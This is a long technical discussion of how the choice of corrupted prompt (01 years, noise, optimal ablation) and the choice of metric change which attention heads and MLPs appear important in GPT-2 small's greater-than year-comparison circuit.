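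The proof doesn't cover the 01 swap. The 01 version of a prompt keeps the original noun and century, so its activations still contain information about the original prompt. Li and Janson call this partial ablation. A random-year replacement that keeps the noun and century is also partial.

Li and Janson compared these methods on all 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, but only for the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling, which takes the value from another randomly drawn prompt. They attribute the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing, since the optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do.

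They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared each ranking with the one from swapping names, which is that task's equivalent of 01 on greater-than. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore changes which components look important as well as how important they look. The exact figures may not hold for greater-than, which relies on different heads.

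Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a trained constant, so it doesn't measure any contribution that is the same on every prompt. If head 7.10 only added a fixed push towards late years, the constant could reproduce it perfectly and the head would look unimportant. This is reasonable when studying how GPT-2 uses the start year, but less so when studying everything that contributes to its valid answers.

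*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses optimal ablation as one of its replacements. It trains each vector for up to 1,000 steps, then uses the trained vectors in the circuit search. The training minimises the language-modelling loss on the task, whereas Li and Janson minimise the distance from the original model's predictions. A constant that makes the answers better than the original model's would therefore do well on *MIB*'s objective but not on theirs.

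### Gaussian noise

On the year task, Zhang and Nanda also tried adding Gaussian noise to the embedding of the YY token instead of replacing YY with 01. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. They then ran the model on this noisy input and restored one head's clean output at a time. Restoring head 7.10 shows how much of the correct behaviour returns when its output again carries information about 41.

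The noisy vector still contains the embedding of 41, but it no longer corresponds to any year. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so it has nine times the variance. After GPT-2 rescales the vector to a standard size, as it does before each layer's attention and MLP, only roughly a tenth of the squared length comes from the original embedding, ignoring the position embedding.

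Noise provides no wrong answer to compare with the right one. If a researcher replaces "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in", the wrong answer is "Rome", but adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" doesn't specify another city. Zhang and Nanda dealt with this by using the wrong answer from the ordinary replacement for both methods. The problem is milder on greater-than because the score uses the clean start year to divide the years into right and wrong ones. It is still hard to predict what GPT-2 should do with a noisy start year, whereas a 01 prompt should make the years from 02 to 41 more likely.

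Zhang and Nanda mainly object that noise takes the model out of distribution, into internal states unlike those that occur in training. Components may then behave abnormally, and restoring one head may fail to help because the components that use its output no longer work properly. The head would look unimportant for reasons unrelated to its normal role.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence comes from the indirect-object task. In the example about Mary and John, "Mary" appears twice and the answer is the other name. GPT-2 small has "name-mover" heads that attend from the last position to a name and copy it into the answer. On 500 clean prompts, an average of 0.58 of these heads' attention was on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "Mary" with "John", the two names switched roles and the attention pattern switched with them. When they added noise to the second "Mary" instead,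 attention was split, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

Zhang and Nanda take the nearly even split to mean that noise disrupts the heads' internal mechanism. But a working head should also split its attention this way if it no longer receives information about which name occurs twice. In Li and Janson's terms, this looks like deletion. Total attention on the two names fell a little, from at least 0.58 to 0.47, but this is weak evidence that the mechanism was disrupted.

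A follow-up experiment is more convincing. The name-mover heads depend on earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads, for information about which name to avoid. Zhang and Nanda restored these earlier heads' clean values. After a name swap, this recovered the model's preference for the correct name, with a logit difference of 1.04. After noise, the logit difference reached only 0.49 and the name-mover heads' normal attention did not return. This suggests that noise removed more than the information the S-inhibition heads carry, since restoring that information should otherwise have worked in both cases.

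Noise also gave a misleading result for head 0.10, an early head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Under noise, it appeared to hurt performance on two of Zhang and Nanda's three measures. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because the head reads the noisy embedding almost directly.

Li and Janson offer further evidence from factual recall in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. They used either noise or a trained constant to remove the subject of a sentence, then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last position. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the correct answer's probability, whereas the highest figure with noise was 20.2%. Noise also spread the apparent effect over more of the model, with an average recovery of 7.0% for groups centred on layers 15 to 23, compared with 1.7% for the constant.

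When Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs on a similar factual task, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as ordinary replacements did, but on some arithmetic problems ordinary replacements gave the sharper result. The case against noise on the year task therefore rests partly on analogy with other tasks, although Zhang and Nanda did find that noise and the 01 replacement identify different attention heads on the year task.

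### Is 01 in distribution?

Zhang and Nanda recommend symmetric token replacement (STR), which swaps an important token for a similar one. They say that whenever they use STR, the corrupted prompt is "identically distributed as a fresh draw of a clean prompt". But on the greater-than task, they follow earlier work and replace every start year with 01.

Random-year replacement fits that description, provided that the new year comes from the same distribution as the old one. A constant can't fit it, because fresh draws of a clean prompt would vary, with years such as 23, 41 and 70, and in the original dataset would never include 01.

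01 is still not as bad as noise. "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17" is an ordinary sentence. It lies outside the distribution of the task's clean prompts, but GPT-2 has presumably seen many sentences like it in training, so the argument that noise puts the model into unfamiliar states applies much less to 01. However, 01 lacks the symmetry that makes STR attractive, since the clean and corrupted prompts can't exchange roles.

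### Direct comparisons on greater-than

The most detailed comparison comes from Li and Janson, who searched for greater-than circuits using 01, the mean, resampling and optimal constants. Their example prompts have slightly different wording, such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18". For each type of replacement, they looked for a small set of connections that keeps the output close to the full model's when everything else receives replacement values. They also tested random sets of 200 to 300 connections, less than 1% of the total. The table shows the KL divergence from the full model's output:

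| Replacement | Random circuits | Optimised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.010 | 0.033 |
| Resampled prompt | 2.109 | 0.056 |
| 01 | 1.785 | 0.021 |
| Optimal constant | 0.900 | 0.029 |

In a random circuit, nearly the whole model receives replacement values, so these figures mostly reflect what the replacement does to the output. The two constants produce losses of about 1, while 01 and resampled prompts produce about twice as much. This fits the fact that constants delete the year, which should make the model spread its probability over many answers. Activations from another prompt supply a wrong year instead, and the model can then put high probability on answers that suit that year.

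The gaps are much smaller for the optimised circuits, and the order changes. Li and Janson write that optimal ablation gives by far the lowest loss on this task, but 01 gives a lower loss in these results, probably because they trained the constants for only 200 batches here, compared with 10,000 in their main experiments.

Random circuits had a loss of 0.900 with optimal constants, about 30 times that of the optimised circuit. The trained constants therefore couldn't make up for the missing components, which is evidence against the concern that optimal ablation could make any part of the model appear to do the task.

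The replacement also affects how well the manual circuit compares with the best circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a 42% lower loss than the manual circuit. Under the other three replacements, even smaller circuits had losses 70% to 84% lower. Li and Janson conclude that the manual circuit scores worse under the older methods because of spoofing. Alternatively, the constants trained separately for each circuit may compensate for some of what that circuit lacks, which would also bring the manual circuit closer to the best one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) argues more generally that the replacement partly determines which task a circuit has to perform.

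Resampling is the closest of the four to random-year replacement, but it changes more than the year. Li and Janson might pair a prompt about a conflict that began in 1889 with one about a deal that began in 1547, so the noun and century change too. Any of these changes could explain why the loss is higher for resampling than for 01. Li and Janson also used resampling on greater-than to compare their search method with Edge Pruning, but they kept the replacement fixed in that experiment.

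*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) likewise tests a search method, so it doesn't show whether a different replacement year would have led to the same circuits. On greater-than, it uses 01 prompts and probability difference, with 500 examples for finding circuits and 500 for evaluating them. Its method treats the same connection at different token positions separately, and finds circuits that are about as faithful with far fewer connections.

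None of these experiments isolates the choice of year. A suitable test would keep the noun and century fixed, patch the same heads with 01 and with random years, and report results separately for replacement years above and below the true start year. If head 7.10 mattered in both cases, that would be good evidence that it carries the year and doesn't just produce an unusual output at 01.

### Attribution without a corrupted prompt

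Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checks the circuit without using corrupted prompts. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the input to each MLP in GPT-2 small and represents it with a small number of active features. Each feature helps predict the output of that MLP and of every later one. The paper traces the ten most likely answers to a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", back to the features that contributed most to them. It then runs about 100 prompts with different start years to see which answers each feature raises or lowers.

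The results broadly agree with the role the original study gave the late MLPs. The most influential features tend to be in later layers, and several promote larger years and suppress smaller ones. However, the strongest feature for the answer 18, in layer 8, favours years above 12, and especially above 60, whatever the start year is, so it can support the wrong answer 62 after 1790. Another feature contributes only when the start year is between 06 and 14, and one only when it is 11. Others favour multiples of five, or favour even numbers when the start year is odd.

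Some of this variety probably comes from choosing the features using only one prompt. A start year of 11 would favor features for low years, and Goodfire suggest that combining many prompts might give cleaner results.

The replication can't confirm the separate roles of MLPs 8 to 11. A feature in layer 8 can account for part of the output of MLPs 9, 10 and 11, and Goodfire add up these contributions before measuring the effect on the answer. Much of a large effect from a layer 8 feature could therefore come through MLP 10. The analysis also doesn't identify which attention heads carry the start year.

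This method needs no corrupted prompt, but it implicitly compares each feature with an inactive one, because it calculates a feature's contribution as its activation multiplied by its effect on each answer. This resembles zero ablation. The full contribution of the layer 8 feature that favours late years after almost any start year is counted, but if that feature is about equally active after 1701 and 1711, swapping in its 01 value would hardly change the answer. The same swap would remove the whole contribution of the feature that contributes only after 1711.

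## How the choice of measure changes a component's apparent effect

A patched run produces a logit for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the researcher has to reduce these to a single score. Accuracy would be too coarse because GPT-2's most probable answer is valid on essentially every prompt, and a patch could do a lot of damage without changing that answer.

Hanna and colleagues used probability difference. Zhang and Nanda compared three other measures on the task. Write z(y) for the logit of the two-digit year y, and p(y) for its probability:

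- Valid-year probability: V = sum of p(y) over all y > YY
- Summed-logit difference: S = (sum of z(y) over all y > YY) − (sum of z(y) over all y < YY)
- KL divergence: K = sum over all tokens t of P_clean(t) · log[P_clean(t) / P(t)]

P_clean is the model's output distribution in the clean run, and P is its distribution in the run that the researcher is scoring.

Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations in corrupted runs, so they measured how far each patch moved the score away from its corrupted value. For valid-year probability, the effect is V_patched − V_corrupted. For KL divergence it is K_corrupted − K_patched, because a smaller divergence is better. They also normalised the logit measure:

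Normalised effect = (S_patched − S_corrupted) / (S_clean − S_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean score completely.

Dividing every component's effect by the same number can't change their ranking. But on this task the gap between the clean and corrupted scores varies a lot with the start year. Suppose GPT-2 adds 1 to the logit of every valid year. Replacing 1741 with 1701 then lowers S by 39, one for each year from 02 to 40. For a start year of 05 the gap is only 3, and for 02 it is zero. Dividing prompt by prompt would therefore give the lowest start years far more weight, so averaging the scores before dividing is safer.

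### How the two probability measures are related

Let W be the total probability of the years from 00 to YY, and R the probability of all tokens that aren't two-digit years. Since V + W + R = 1, W equals 1 − V − R, and therefore:

Probability difference = V − W = 2V − 1 + R

If a patch leaves R unchanged, it changes the probability difference twice as much as it changes the valid-year probability. If this holds for every patch, the two measures rank all components the same way.

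Valid-year probability and probability difference (valid-year minus invalid-year probability) can rank components differently when a patch moves probability to or from tokens that aren't years. Suppose that patching component A moves 10 percentage points of probability from valid to invalid years, while patching component B moves 12 points from valid years to non-year tokens. Valid-year probability falls by 10 points for A and 12 for B, so B looks more important. Probability difference falls by 20 points for A but only 12 for B, so A looks more important by that measure.

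The unpatched model leaves little room for this. GPT-2's average probability difference is 81.7%, so other tokens get at most 18.3% of the probability and valid years get between 81.7% and about 90.9%. A patch could raise R, though.

Hanna and colleagues count sensitivity to off-task output as an advantage of their measure. When a model that favours valid years starts to produce something other than a year, those years lose probability and the score falls. But if the model favours invalid years, as it probably does on most 01 prompts, off-task output raises the score.

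Probability difference can make general damage to the model look like recovery. Suppose it is +80% in the clean run and −80% in the corrupted run. If a patch to the corrupted run damages the model so badly that it stops producing years, the score rises to 0%, which looks like recovering half of the lost performance. Valid-year probability would correctly fall to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive with logit differences, which arises because the corrupted model tends to favour the wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues' own search largely avoided the problem because they patched clean runs, where the score starts high.

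### Saturation

Both probability measures flatten near their limits. A convenient way to see this is through the log-odds of a valid answer, log[V / (1 − V)]. If a patch always lowers the log-odds by 1, the fall in probability depends on where the model started:

| Valid-year probability before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 1.7 points |
| 0.90 | 0.768 | 13.2 points |
| 0.50 | 0.269 | 23.1 points |

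Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example, in which adding 2 to a logit raises a probability by either 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the baseline. They regard logits as the more natural unit for a transformer because each component adds its output to the residual stream, so it can easily add a fixed amount to a logit but not to a probability.

Saturation doesn't change the ranking of components on a single prompt, because a larger fall in log-odds always means a larger fall in probability. It can change the ranking when researchers average over prompts. For example, half the prompts might start at a valid-year probability of 0.99 and half at 0.50. Suppose patching component A lowers the log-odds by 2 on the confident prompts only, while patching B lowers them by 1 on the uncertain prompts only. A has twice the average effect on the log-odds, but it lowers valid-year probability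 by about 3 points on average, compared with nearly 12 for B. Probability measures therefore give more weight to components that matter on prompts where GPT-2 is unsure.

Saturation also changes how large one component's effect appears relative to another's. When Hanna and colleagues replaced each MLP's direct connection to the logits, performance fell by 56% for MLP 10 and 14% for MLP 8, a ratio of four to one. If almost no probability goes to tokens other than years, these figures correspond to falls in the log-odds of roughly 1.5 and 0.55, a ratio of a little under three to one. The conversion is rough because it uses averages instead of individual prompts.

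### Why the summed logits don't balance

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly because it cancels effects unrelated to choosing the right answer. In the indirect-object task, a head might raise the logits of all names, which is useful but doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes that head's contribution.

The equivalent on greater-than is a component that raises every two-digit year, perhaps because it detects that a year should come next. Here the cancellation fails. There are 99 − YY years above the start year but YY years below it, so adding a constant c to every logit from 00 to 99 changes the summed-logit difference by:

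c × (99 − 2·YY)

With c = 0.1, the score rises by 5.9 when the start year is 20 and falls by 6.1 when it is 80, even though the relative probabilities of the years do not change in either case. A component that did compare years, adding 0.05 to each year above YY and subtracting 0.05 from each year below it, would change the score by only about 5.

More basically, the unequal sums make the summed-logit difference depend on the logits' baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this baseline is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every logit in the vocabulary doesn't change the model's output. That shift also leaves the difference between two single logits unchanged, but at a start year of 20 it would raise the summed-logit difference by 59. TransformerLens, a software library for experiments of this kind, shifts the logits to have a mean of zero by default. That fixes the baseline, but a component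 can still raise the years' logits relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

Averaging over prompts removes most of the imbalance if the boost is constant. The start years from 02 to 98 have a mean of 50, so a boost of 0.1 shifts the average score by only −0.1. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 300 prompts, so if they drew each start year with equal probability, chance variation would typically shift the average by about another 0.3 in either direction.

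The errors no longer cancel if the boost depends on the start year. Hanna and colleagues found such a neuron in MLP 10, the tenth most important in that layer. It lowers the logits of all years, but only for roughly the last ten start years. If restoring its clean activation lowers every year's logit by 0.1 when the start year is 93, the summed-logit difference rises by 8.7, because there are many more years below 93 than above it. The neuron appears to help with the comparison even though it lowers 92 and 94 equally. Prompts with low start years don't offset this error because the neuron doesn't have this effect on them.

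(An exactly uniform push would change probability difference only by moving probability between years and other tokens. This neuron's high rank under that measure suggests that its push isn't quite uniform, or that GPT-2 gives other tokens a noticeable share when few valid years remain.)

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) later drew the line between right and wrong answers slightly differently. In *APP*, a method for speeding up path patching, they use a logit difference on greater-than for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. With a start year of 73, they count 74 to 98 as right and 00 to 73 as wrong, which gives 25 right answers and 74 wrong ones. If the logits in each set are summed, adding 0.1 to all 99 logits lowers the score by 4.9. If they are averaged, the score doesn't change. Andersen and colleagues interpret a positive score to mean that the model gives the correct answer more probability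 than the incorrect one. That is true for two single tokens, but it doesn't follow for sums over sets of different sizes.

### Averaged logits and log-odds

The simplest repair is to divide each sum by the number of years in it:

Averaged-logit difference = (mean of z(y) over y > YY) − (mean of z(y) over y < YY)

A constant added to every year's logit now cancels on each prompt. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used this measure on another task with many right answers. They tested whether a model expects an animate noun after "The bridge was inspected by the" and an inanimate one after "The bridge was flooded by the". They compared several measures before choosing the difference between the mean logits of the two kinds of noun.

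Punzo and colleagues used 450 nouns of each kind for GPT-2 small, so plain sums would also have balanced. Averaging matters much more in the greater-than task, because the number of years on each side of the start year varies. A start year of 02 has 97 years above it and 2 below, while a start year of 98 has 1 above and 98 below.

Averaging can give a single year too much weight. When the start year is 98, the logit of 99 alone counts as much as the logits of all 98 lower years together. Both averages and sums also weight likely and unlikely answers equally within each set, even though GPT-2 favours roughly the first 15 to 20 years after the start year.

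Suppose that, on the 1741 prompt, a component adds 1 to the logits of 42 to 56 and subtracts 0.5 from those of 57 to 99. The mean logit of the valid years falls by about 0.11 and the sum of their logits falls by 6.5, so the component appears harmful on both measures. But if most of GPT-2's probability is on 42 to 56, the component makes a valid answer more likely.

A better option may be the log-odds of valid against invalid years:

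Log-odds = log[sum of exp z(y) over y > YY] − log[sum of exp z(y) over y ≤ YY] = log(V / W)

When other tokens receive no probability, this equals the quantity from the discussion of saturation. It cancels a uniform boost exactly and doesn't flatten as the probability of valid years approaches 0% or 100%. It also gives more weight to years with higher probability, so it would correctly measure the effect of the component in the last example.

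The log-odds have two main disadvantages. A researcher can split summed and averaged logits into a direct contribution from each head and MLP, because they are linear in the final residual stream apart from GPT-2's normalisation step, but can't split the log-odds this way. The log-odds also ignore all tokens except two-digit years, so the score would still be excellent if a patch left only 1% of the probability on those years but nearly all of that on valid ones. A researcher should therefore report R alongside the log-odds.

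No published greater-than study seems to use these log-odds, and averaged logits have no clear precedent on the task either, though both are easy to compute from outputs researchers already have.

### Whether the start year counts as an answer

On the 1741 prompt, probability difference counts 41 as a wrong answer. The summed-logit difference leaves out 41 because it compares the years above 41 with the years below 41.

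The start year matters, though it is one year out of a hundred, because the circuit's attention heads write their spike there. Hanna and colleagues found that the heads raised the start year more than any other token in the vocabulary, including words and punctuation. The part of this signal that reaches the logits directly makes the start year, a wrong answer, more likely.

Suppose that GPT-2 gives 90% of its probability to valid years and 10% to invalid ones, including 1% to 41. A head then adds 2 to the logit of 41 and changes nothing else:

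- Probability difference falls from 80% to about 69%.
- Valid-year probability falls from 90% to about 85%, because 41 takes some of its share.
- The summed-logit difference doesn't change.

Counting 41 as wrong would lower the summed-logit difference by only 2, much less than the effect of even a small boost to all years. Leaving out the start year therefore matters less for summed logits than it would for probabilities.

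The omission creates a small bias with 01 prompts. In the corrupted run, a head may write a spike at 01, and restoring its clean output moves the spike to 41. The summed-logit difference counts the fall at 01 as an improvement, since 01 is below 41, but leaves out the rise at 41. The head's measured effect therefore increases somewhat just because the spike moved. Probability difference counts both years as wrong, so the fall and the rise offset each other, though not necessarily exactly.

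### What else KL divergence measures

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with the clean one, so the researcher doesn't have to decide which answers are right. A circuit also can't improve its score by outperforming the full model. As Conmy and colleagues note, a circuit's logit difference can be higher or lower than the full model's, whereas KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match.

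KL divergence is useful when some components hurt performance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how a circuit could appear to recover all of a model's performance by including only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones. KL divergence penalises any departure from the model's actual output, but this includes changes that have nothing to do with the task.

On greater-than, it is possible to separate these changes exactly. Divide the vocabulary into valid years, invalid years and other tokens. Then:

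K = K_between + V_clean · K_valid + W_clean · K_invalid + R_clean · K_other

K_between measures changes in the total probabilities of the three groups. The other terms measure changes in how the model distributes probability *within* each group. Only K_between concerns whether the model answers with a valid year, but the term for changes among valid years has a weight of about 0.8 to 0.9, because valid years hold most of the clean probability.

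Suppose the clean model spreads 90% of its probability evenly over 42 to 61 and gives the other 10% to invalid years. One patch spreads the 90% evenly over 42 to 99 instead. Another lowers valid-year probability from 90% to 76.8% but keeps the proportions among valid years and among invalid years the same. The first patch has no effect on probability difference, and the second lowers it by 26 points. Yet KL divergence is about 0.96 nats for the first and 0.06 nats for the second.

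KL divergence could give a high score to a component that mainly stores how long wars tend to last. That component helps GPT-2 complete the sentence but isn't needed to compare two numbers. Hanna and colleagues consider KL divergence harder to interpret and less specific to the task, and suggest using it when performance is hard to quantify.

The direction of patching also matters. Noising starts from the clean run, where KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so small changes barely increase it. If the valid years start with a total probability of 90%, lowering their log-odds by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.0005, less than a hundredth of the divergence from lowering them by 1. Under noising, KL divergence therefore makes the effects of minor components look even smaller. Denoising generally avoids this problem because the corrupted run starts well away from the minimum.

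### Can a probability near zero hide harmful components?

Zhang and Nanda object to probability as a metric mainly because it can't fall below zero. If the corrupted prompt has already made the right answer very unlikely, restoring a harmful component can't lower its probability much further.

Zhang and Nanda found an example in the indirect-object task, where heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the correct name. After a name swap, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. They flagged a head if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads, which here required a fall of about 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they did not flag it using probability, but they did using logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original correct name had a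 probability of only 0.0005, and they detected both heads using logit difference but neither using probability.

Whether this happens on greater-than depends on how much probability the valid years keep when the start year is 01. Many of them should keep some, because every answer that is valid after 1741 is also valid after 1701. The two simplified cases from earlier give a sense of the range. In one, the corrupted model spreads its probability evenly over 02 to 99, and in the other, over just 02 to 21:

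| Clean start year | Valid-year probability, spread over 02–99 | Valid-year probability, spread over 02–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 05 | 96% | 80% |
| 20 | 81% | 5% |
| 41 | 59% | 0% |
| 90 | 9% | 0% |
| Average, 02 to 98 | 50% | 10% |

The closest measurement is again the probability difference of −36.6% that Hanna and colleagues found when they gave the circuit 01 inputs, which implies an average valid-year probability of at most 31.7%. The rest of the model still had clean inputs, so a complete 01 run would probably score lower. An average valid-year probability between 10% and 30% seems plausible, well above the 3% at which head 11.10's effect was hidden.

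The average is misleading, however, because the remaining probability is mostly on prompts with low start years. If GPT-2 gives much higher probability to years soon after 01, prompts with start years from 21 upwards (78 of the 97 start years) may have almost no probability left to lose. A harmful component could then have a visible effect on only about a fifth of the prompts, and averaging over all of them would dilute that effect. So the floor probably makes harmful components harder to detect on this task, but it shouldn't hide them completely.

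Subtracting the probability of the invalid years doesn't help, because when both V and R are near zero, probability difference is already near its minimum of −100%. Noising has a limit at the other end of the scale. The average probability difference on the clean run is 81.7%, so removing a harmful component can raise it by at most 18.3 points.

Zhang and Nanda's results on the task give only limited support to the concern. With 01 prompts, KL divergence detected one harmful head that valid-year probability missed, but the summed-logit difference also missed it, so the floor can't be the whole explanation.

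Researchers still disagree about which kind of measure to prefer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several and trusting logit difference most when they conflict. Their argument is convincing when the model chooses between two names. But the year-comparison task uses a summed logit difference, which lacks one of the main advantages they cite because it doesn't cancel an equal boost to every answer's logit on a single prompt.

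*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, argues for using both logits and probabilities. Logits can reveal that a component pushes an answer down even when the answer's probability is too close to zero to show the change. Probabilities show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary, which helps distinguish an effect on that answer from a shift in all the logits. They also make it easier to compare models whose logits have different scales.

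For greater-than, a researcher could get most of these benefits by recording V, W and R for every prompt and patch. Anyone could then calculate valid-year probability, probability difference and log-odds from the same run, and check whether a component changes the choice between years or only the probability of producing a year.

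## Which attention heads appear under each combination

An appendix to Zhang and Nanda's paper gives the most direct evidence on how the corruption method and metric affect which heads appear important. They ran GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts, restored one attention head's clean output at a time across all token positions, and averaged the effects over 300 prompts. They corrupted the start year either by replacing its last two digits with 01 or by adding Gaussian noise to its embedding, and scored the results with summed-logit difference, valid-year probability and KL divergence.

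The table lists the attention heads detected under each combination. A head is positive if restoring it moves the score towards its clean value, and negative if restoring it moves the score further away. The table separates positive heads that belong to the reference circuit from those that don't. The circuit's seven heads are 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1.

| Corruption | Measure | Positive, in the reference circuit | Positive, outside it | Negative |
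|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Summed-logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 (4 of 7) | 10.4 | none |
| 01 | Valid-year probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 (3 of 7) | none | none |
| 01 | KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 (4 of 7) | none | 10.7 |
| Noise | Summed-logit difference | 7.10, 9.1 (2 of 7) | 0.9, 8.10, 10.4 | 6.1, 8.6, 9.5 |
| Noise | Valid-year probability and KL divergence (same positive heads) | 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 9.1 (5 of 7) | 6.1, 7.11 | 5.9, 7.6 (with one or both measures) |

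Only heads 7.10 and 9.1 appear under every combination. Head 8.11 appears with all three metrics under 01 corruption and with none under noise. Heads 5.5 and 8.8 appear only with noise, and 5.1 never appears.

### The detection rule

Zhang and Nanda very probably count a head as detected on the year task if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean. They use this rule for the indirect-object task and for a task in which a small model completes Python documentation. They don't restate it for the year task, but they also call the heads listed there "detections".

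The rule has no fixed minimum effect. Suppose four heads each restore 10% of the lost performance and the other 140 restore nothing. The threshold is then about 3.6%, and all four pass. If one of the four restored 60% instead, the threshold would rise to about 11% and the other three would no longer pass, although their effects had not changed.

A head's absence from a row can therefore mean that its effect was small, or that a few other heads had very large effects. It can also mean that the head narrowly missed the threshold. Head 6.9 is on the 01 list for summed logits and KL divergence but not for probability, and its effect may have been just above the threshold for the first two metrics and just below it for the third.

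The rule also detects heads when none stands out. If the effects of the 144 heads followed a bell curve, about 4.6% of them, or six to seven heads, would lie at least two standard deviations from the mean. The noise rows contain seven to nine heads each, counting both signs, and the 01 rows contain three to five. This is roughly what one would expect if the effects were spread widely over the model with noise and concentrated in a few heads with 01.

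### Recounting against the reference circuit

Zhang and Nanda call the 01 results "fairly reasonable" because earlier studies had also found heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. They describe the noise results as "extremely noisy" and inconsistent with those studies.

The recount only partly supports this. Noise with probability or KL divergence recovers five of the seven reference heads, more than any 01 row. Its list also includes two heads from outside the circuit, 6.1 and 7.11. These are the two heads that Hanna and colleagues added for the number-sequence prompt, and 6.1 is also on their poster. All seven positive heads therefore have some independent connection to how GPT-2 continues years.

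Such a list is very unlikely to arise by chance. If seven of the 144 heads were picked at random, the probability of including at least five reference heads would be about one in a million. The heads that bring the start year to the last position all lie in the middle of the model, so it is fairer to pick only from the 60 heads in layers 5 to 9. The probability is then about 1 in 13,000.

The 01 lists still contain fewer heads outside the reference set. All three positive heads in the probability row and all four in the KL row are reference heads. A researcher who wants a short list with few false leads would prefer these rows, while one who wants to miss as few heads as possible might prefer the noise rows for the same measures.

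The reference circuit is an imperfect standard for either purpose, because Hanna and colleagues found it with 01 replacements and chose its heads from heatmaps without a numerical cut-off. If anything, their use of 01 replacements should favour the 01 rows in the comparison, which makes the high count for noise more surprising.

The heads listed in the original paper's text don't all match those in its figure captions. All three 01 rows contain 7.10 and 8.11, as in the text, and none contains 7.11 or 8.10.

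### How noisy are the noise results?

Zhang and Nanda base their verdict partly on plots of every head's effect. They see a few heads stand out clearly with 01 corruption, but little localisation with noise. A list of detected heads can't show this difference, because the detection rule picks the most extreme heads however many others come close. Most of the top heads in the noise plot could be right even if the plot is diffuse.

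They also write that the heads found with the two corruptions are "mostly disjoint", with little overlap except 7.10 and 9.1. However, their results include two more shared heads. Head 6.9 appears with both corruptions under KL divergence, and 10.4 appears with both under summed logits. When the measures are pooled, four of the five positive heads found with 01 also appear with noise, and only 8.11 does not. "Mostly disjoint" is a better description of the heads found with noise, since six of those ten positive heads never appear with 01.

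The row for noise with summed logits is the best evidence for their conclusion. It contains only two reference heads, 7.10 and 9.1. It also contains three heads with negative effects and head 0.9, which is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly.

One of those three, 6.1, has a positive effect on both probability and KL divergence under the same corruption, so the choice of measure reverses its apparent role. This could happen if restoring 6.1 raises the logits of the years soon after the start year and slightly lowers those of many later years. GPT-2 puts most of its probability on the nearer years, so the probability of valid years would rise, but the sum of their logits could fall. Alternatively, 6.1 may raise every year's logit, mostly on prompts with late start years, where wrong years outnumber right ones.

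The Python task has a similar pattern. When Zhang and Nanda scored the runs by probability, they found the same two heads at the last position, 3.0 and 3.6, with either noise or token replacement. When they combined noise with logit difference, they detected seven positive heads and four negative ones at that position. They note that probability was the exception to the noisy results on this task. In both cases, the problem seems to come more from combining noise with a logit measure than from noise alone.

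One possible reason noise reveals more of the reference heads is that it leaves less of a competing signal. When a researcher restores head 5.5 in a 01 run, the later MLPs receive a signal for 41 from that head and for 01 from the others. In a noisy run, the other heads may carry no clear year, so a weak signal for 41 could have more influence. This hypothesis doesn't explain why head 8.11 disappears under noise.

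Repeating the experiment with several independent draws of noise could test how stable the lists are. If 5.5 and 8.8 kept appearing while the extra heads changed, that would suggest noise adds random errors to a mostly correct result. If 8.11 were consistently missing, its omission would be systematic, perhaps because noise disrupts something the head depends on.

### Head 10.4

Zhang and Nanda detected head 10.4, which is outside the reference circuit, with summed logits under both corruptions, but not with probability or KL divergence under either. It is the clearest case of a head whose importance depends on the metric.

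Head 10.4 may appear because it copies the start year, as the reference heads do. Restoring it in a 01 run would then move a spike from 01 to 41, which would raise the summed-logit difference because that metric leaves out the start year. But there is no particular reason to expect a spike at 01 in a noisy run, so this doesn't explain why 10.4 also appears with noise.

Head 10.4 seems more likely to change many years' logits by small amounts. If restoring it adds 0.1 to the logit of each valid year from 62 to 99 on the 1741 prompt, the summed-logit difference rises by 3.8. GPT-2 gives those late years little probability after 1741, so the other two measures would barely change. The result could be similar if restoring the head raised every year's logit by an amount that depended on the start year.

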